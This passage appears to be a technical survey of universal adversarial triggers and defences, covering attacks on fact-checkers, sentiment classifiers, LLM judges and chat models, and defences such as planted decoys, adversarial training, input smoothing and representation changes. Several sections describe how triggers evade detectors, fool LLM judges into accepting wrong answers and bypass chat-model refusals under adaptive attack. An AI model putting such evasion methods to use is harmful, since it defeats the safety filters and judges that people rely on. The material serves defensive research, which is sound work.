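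They added a second objective to the search. A separate model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, and its loss is low when the claim with the trigger still means the same as the original. Write e and o for a word's embeddings in the fact-checker and in the similarity model, and g and h for the gradients of the two losses. The search then prefers the replacement word with the lowest

$$(e'-e)\cdot g + (o'-o)\cdot h.$$

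Only one of the 18 best triggers from the joint search was a negation, but the attack was much weaker. The fact-checker's F1 was 0.87 without triggers, 0.60 with triggers from the ordinary search and 0.76 with those from the joint search. When the attack aimed to turn "supported" into "refuted", F1 was 0.06 with the ordinary search and 0.70 with the joint search. Much of the original attack's apparent success had therefore come from changing the truth of the claim.

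A perplexity check would not detect either kind of trigger. Average perplexity was 11.9 for the original claims and 13.0 with either set of triggers, but the standard deviation across claims was above 45, so the increase from one added word is too small to stand out.

Atanasova and colleagues then had GPT-2 write a new claim from a piece of evidence and five trigger words, at least one of which had to appear in the claim. Annotators gave an average quality score of 4.63 to claims built from the joint search's triggers and 4.33 to those from the ordinary search. The fact-checker's F1 was 0.64 on the joint-search claims and 0.53 on the ordinary-search claims. The claims differ for every piece of evidence, so only the trigger words are universal in this part of the attack. A comparison with claims written from random words would show how much of the drop in F1 comes from the triggers and how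 much from GPT-2's writing.

#### Filtering by part of speech

Arockiaraj and colleagues used a simpler method in 2026. They ran the usual gradient search for three-word triggers but kept only candidates that fit common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun. They also subtracted 0.00005 times the phrase's GPT-2 perplexity from the score they were maximising. Perplexity ranged up to 100,000 and the classifier's loss ranged from 0 to 5, so a difference of 1,000 in perplexity changed the score by only 0.05. The penalty therefore removes phrases with extremely high perplexity but hardly distinguishes between the rest.

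The attack lost little strength. Accuracy fell to 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones, compared with 8.6% and 9.3% for their unrestricted search. But the phrases are grammatical expressions of praise or contempt, such as "wondrously radiant vitality", so they may change the sentiment a reader would assign. Arockiaraj and colleagues report no human ratings and no test against a filter, so their examples are the only evidence that the triggers look natural.

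### Planted decoys

A defender can also decide in advance which triggers the attacker will find. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, did this by training false weaknesses into a classifier. Their method, DARCY, works in three steps:

1. For each label, choose a few decoy words. A good decoy for "positive" moves the model's last-layer output for negative texts far from where negative texts usually lie. Decoys for one label should have similar embeddings, and decoys for different labels should not.
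2. Put the decoys in front of some texts with other labels, relabel those texts, and train on them together with the normal data. With "queen gambit" as the decoy for "positive", the model learns that a negative review beginning with those words is positive.
3. Train a second classifier, the detector, to recognise from the last-layer output whether a text contains a decoy.

An attacker who runs a gradient search on this model will probably find a decoy, because the decoys lower the loss easily. The detector is more useful than a string search for the decoys because the attacker may find a neighbouring word with a similar effect, which a string search would miss.

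When attackers did not know about the decoys, the detector separated attacked texts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in most tests, and on average it wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary texts. The classifier's performance on ordinary texts barely changed. A simpler defence, in which the defender attacks the model several times and trains a detector on the triggers found, did about as well on three of the four datasets.

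Le and colleagues then gave the attacker more knowledge. One attacker skipped the 20 best candidates at each step of the search to avoid suspiciously strong words. With one decoy per label, the detector usually caught only 40–50% of these triggers. Five decoys per label raised that to 85–100%, with false alarms on 0.1–9.3% of ordinary texts. For a recurrent network on film reviews, the detector caught 87.6% of triggers and had a false alarm rate of 2.9%. At those rates, if 1% of texts were attacked, only 23% of warnings would be correct, though this is far better than with the perplexity filter.

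Another attacker guessed that there were decoys, attacked the model ten times to collect likely ones, and used them to train a copy of the detector, which it then tried to evade. This almost completely defeated a single decoy, but using ten or more per label brought detection back above 98%. The defence failed when the attacker could use the real detector during the search, with detection falling sharply however many decoys there were.

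Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, developed that last attack further. For each candidate trigger, they compute the classifier's loss and compare the detector's outputs on the altered texts with its outputs on ordinary ones. They discard candidates whose cosine similarity to ordinary outputs is below 0.8, and keep the most damaging of the rest. They call the attack black-box, but it needs the detector's output for every candidate and uses gradients to shortlist words. These are their results against five decoys:

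| Texts and model | Accuracy, no trigger | Accuracy, ordinary trigger | Ordinary triggers caught | Accuracy, evasive trigger | Evasive triggers caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, recurrent | 77.7% | 0.0% | 100% | 24.5% | 36.1% |
| Film reviews, convolutional | 75.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 81.1% | 64.4% | 91.7% | 15.5% | 49.8% |
| News, recurrent | 85.9% | 8.7% | 100% | 52.6% | 28.6% |
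| News, convolutional | 84.8% | 0.0% | 100% | 33.2% | 6.4% |
| News, BERT | 88.0% | 53.3% | 91.1% | 62.7% | 32.4% |

On news, the trigger designed to evade the detector was considerably weaker than the ordinary one. On film reviews with BERT, the evasive trigger did much more damage than the ordinary one, even though its search had an extra restriction, so the ordinary search must have missed a much stronger trigger.

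Adding more decoys as a remedy can make the model less accurate on ordinary texts. Peng and colleagues found that 50 decoys lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on such texts by about 35%. The defence therefore depends on preventing attackers from accessing the detector, including through repeated queries.

Human readers are poor at detecting triggers in long texts. Le and colleagues cut a fake-news classifier's accuracy on real news to 5% by adding a three-token trigger to the articles. They asked 78 people to rate the readability of articles from 1 to 10. With the trigger, the average rating stayed at 7.4 for 250-word articles and fell from 7.4 to 7.0 for 500-word ones.

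### Training against a shared perturbation

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. The ordinary version finds a separate perturbation δᵢ for every input:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \text{Loss}\big(y_i, f_w(x_i+\delta_i)\big),$$

where w stands for the model's weights. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, moved the maximum outside the average, so that all inputs share one δ:

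$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \text{Loss}\big(y_i, f_w(x_i+\delta)\big).$$

In both formulas, the inner level searches for the most harmful perturbation, and the outer level adjusts the weights to reduce the harm.

Adversarial training with a shared δ takes less compute than per-input training because the developer can reuse δ from one batch to the next. In per-input training, each new batch of images needs new perturbations, and finding them may take, say, seven gradient steps. With one more step for the weights, training takes about eight times as much compute as usual. With a shared δ, Shafahi and colleagues update the weights once and δ once per batch, which takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training. They also describe a version that gets both gradients from the same computation and adds almost no overhead.

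They trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, then computed new universal perturbations for each trained network. This tests the defense against an adaptive attacker, who searches for perturbations using the defended model itself.

| Training method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, new universal perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-input, one gradient step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
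| Per-input, several gradient steps | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |

Strong per-input training also protects against universal attacks, since a per-input attacker could choose the same perturbation for every input. But it defends against far more than universal attacks, and this lowers ordinary accuracy. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) likewise reports that a version designed for universal perturbations lowers ordinary accuracy less, and extends the method to models that label every part of a high-resolution image.

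#### Text classifiers

To defend a text model, a developer can perturb embeddings or add real triggers to the training data. Peng and colleagues attacked models hardened with other researchers' embedding-perturbation methods. On news, hardening raised a recurrent network's accuracy under their evasive attack from 52.6% to about 79%. BERT's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 44.6% with one method and 58.5% with another, but fell to 19.4% with a third. Robustness to small changes to embeddings evidently does not guarantee robustness to added words.

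Arockiaraj and colleagues searched for triggers that make a model classify negative reviews as positive, added them to training texts, retrained the model, and repeated the cycle 100 times. In their abstract, they report that accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%, but their detailed results show a rise from 3% to 49%. The 12% figure seems to come from their separate experiment on natural-looking triggers. Accuracy without a trigger rose from 82% to 84%.

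Arockiaraj and colleagues do not make fully clear whether the final test used new triggers. They reran the search in every cycle, and accuracy under attack fluctuated between cycles, which suggests that the triggers kept changing. But they do not specify whether they measured accuracy before or after the model had trained on the latest trigger. If they measured it afterward, the result would partly reflect the model's memory of that trigger. They also report no final round of searches from many starting points or with longer triggers.

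The best version trained only on texts with triggers in front, so the model could have learned to give less weight to the opening words. Moving the trigger to the end would test this. Even taken at face value, the results show that the defended model gets about half of the negative reviews wrong.

#### LLM judges

Retraining can remove errors on known triggers while leaving errors on other triggers almost unchanged. Li and colleagues developed *AdvJudge-Zero*, a search that finds strings that make LLM judges accept wrong answers. They retrained a judge built on Llama 3 with 10,000 examples, then tested it on strings from the model family used in training and from other families.

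| Training | Wrongly accepted, same family | Wrongly accepted, other families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Strings found by the search | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| A more varied set of strings | 0.2% | 10.0% |

Testing only the first family would have made the defence look perfect. More varied training data reduced errors on the other families by two-thirds, without making the judge reject correct answers. However, all these strings existed before the retraining, so the table does not show what a new search on the retrained judge would find.

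The same experiment included the retrained judge that Zhao and colleagues published, which had almost never accepted their own ten responses. Against the new pools of strings, it erred on 3.8% and 1.0% of answers, only slightly less often than a judge of the same size without their training, which erred on 4.8% and 1.5%.

### Masking and paraphrasing the input

A smoothing defence runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the input and combines the answers, often by majority vote. The alterations may break the trigger while leaving enough of the text intact for the model to classify it.

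How well this works depends on how fragile the trigger is. Suppose the defender hides each word with probability 30% and the trigger has three words. At least one trigger word disappears in 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the copies, so if losing any word disables the trigger, the model answers most copies correctly. If one surviving word is enough to fool the model, only the 0.3³ = 2.7% of copies that lose all three words are clean. The defender would then have to hide more than 79% of all words to make most copies clean, which would leave little of the text.

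Earlier robustness guarantees assumed that almost any random change to a text would undo an attack tailored to it, but *CR-UTP* (2024) points out that a universal trigger may survive changes to everything around it. Masking more of the text hides the trigger more often but also lowers accuracy. The paper proposes searching for a prompt that helps the model classify heavily masked text.

Raina and colleagues raise the further objection that random changes and paraphrases may preserve meaning but alter the fluency and style that an LLM judge is supposed to assess. If a candidate writes "He go to school yesterday", a paraphrase may correct the verb and raise the mark. Masking a word in a well-written answer may lower it. Averaging over many copies would not remove the bias, because paraphrasing tends to help weak writers most. This matters less when the judge checks only whether a final answer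 is correct. Raina and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison instead, since their attack phrases had much less effect on it.

### Changing the model's internal representations

Other defences leave the input unchanged and alter the model's internal computations. Ben-Tov and colleagues had traced suffixes' effect on chat models to the attention of a few final tokens, and they designed a defence to weaken that effect. Of the contributions these tokens receive from the user's message, it scales the 1% with the highest attention scores down to a tenth of their size. It requires no training and can be applied without identifying which part of the message is a suffix.

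The defence was tested on 1,500 combinations of a harmful request and a suffix for each of three models. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two benchmarks of ordinary ability fell by at most about two points. All the suffixes came from searches on undefended models. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for a suffix that spreads its influence over many weaker contributions, but no experiment shows how well that would work.

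In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tried to defend against suffixes learned on one chat model and used on another. They suspected that such suffixes transfer because different models represent harmful requests in similar ways, so they trained the defended model to represent these requests differently from a second, unchanged model, the anchor.

To compare two models, they give both the same N requests and make a table for each, K and K′, of how similar the model's activations are for every pair of requests. After centring the tables, they compute

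$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\ \sum_{i,j}K_{ij}'^2}},$$

which is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Training lowers this number for harmful requests. Other terms in the objective push those requests towards the model's refusal direction and keep its behaviour on harmless ones close to the original. The training data contained 30 harmful requests and no adversarial suffixes.

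Of 2,000 attacks from 20 source models, at most 1.1% succeeded against each of five defended models. The success rate fell most for Mistral, from 36%. The effect on usefulness was small but uneven. The refusal rate for harmless requests that sound harmful changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points on the main benchmark, but one model's rate rose by 13 points on another benchmark.

Wertheizer and colleagues checked apparent successes against the defended models by hand and did not count fluent answers with no usable content. If they did not apply the same check to the undefended models, the comparison favours the defence.

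They conclude that only AnchorRep combines safety with usefulness. The rival method Circuit Breakers stopped every transferred attack on Llama 3 but turned 77% of the answers to harmless requests into gibberish. RMU, another rival, did nearly as well as AnchorRep on Llama 3, with 1.0% of transferred attacks succeeding and almost no change in refusals. It missed their standard because 0.1% of its answers to harmless requests were garbled, and the standard allowed none. AnchorRep's advantage over RMU is clear on Mistral, where 34% of the attacks succeeded against RMU.

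The explanation for why the method works is less well supported than the results themselves. Within families of related models, attacks transferred more between models with more similar representations (a rank correlation of 0.91), but between families the correlation was −0.34. On Mistral, training without the term that separates the model from its anchor also reduced transferred attacks to zero. The term instead kept the model usable, as refusals of harmless requests rose by 32 points without it, compared with 4 points for the full method.

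Wertheizer and colleagues also ran five kinds of attack directly on the defended weights, searching separately for each request. Attacks succeeded less often than on the undefended models in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, and more often in none, though with 100 requests each, the smallest differences could be chance. An attack that adjusts embeddings directly, which only someone who can run the model can use, still succeeded on 40–88% of requests to the two largest models. Rewording requests in ordinary text still worked 42% of the time on Llama 3, compared with 50% without the defence.

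### Fixed triggers and adaptive attackers

A defence can look much stronger in a fixed test than in an adaptive one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) re-examined 12 published defences against attacks that bypass chat models' refusals or hide instructions in the text the models read. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which used gradient methods, random search and human attackers, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

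For a test to be convincing, Nasr and colleagues require the attacker to adapt the method to the defence and use considerable resources on the search. Running a standard search on the defended model meets the first condition only in part. AnchorRep's white-box tests, for example, used standard attacks whose objectives had no term to counter the new representations. Peng and colleagues' attack on DARCY included a term to counter that defence, and it exposed weaknesses that Le and colleagues' less informed attackers had missed.

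*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) applies this principle to several defences used together. Researchers had tested some of them on suffixes from an unrestricted gradient search, which are often gibberish and so easy for a filter to catch. The new tests search for fluent text while optimising the quantity that each defence computes, such as a detector's score. The paper also reports which defence it could not attack adaptively within its budget, so that readers do not mistake a missing test for robustness.

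Defences for LLM judges have had less of this scrutiny. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which benchmarks attacks and defences for judges, leaves for future work the case where attackers know the system prompt, filtering rules or detector. An exam board that uses one fixed filter faces this kind of attacker.
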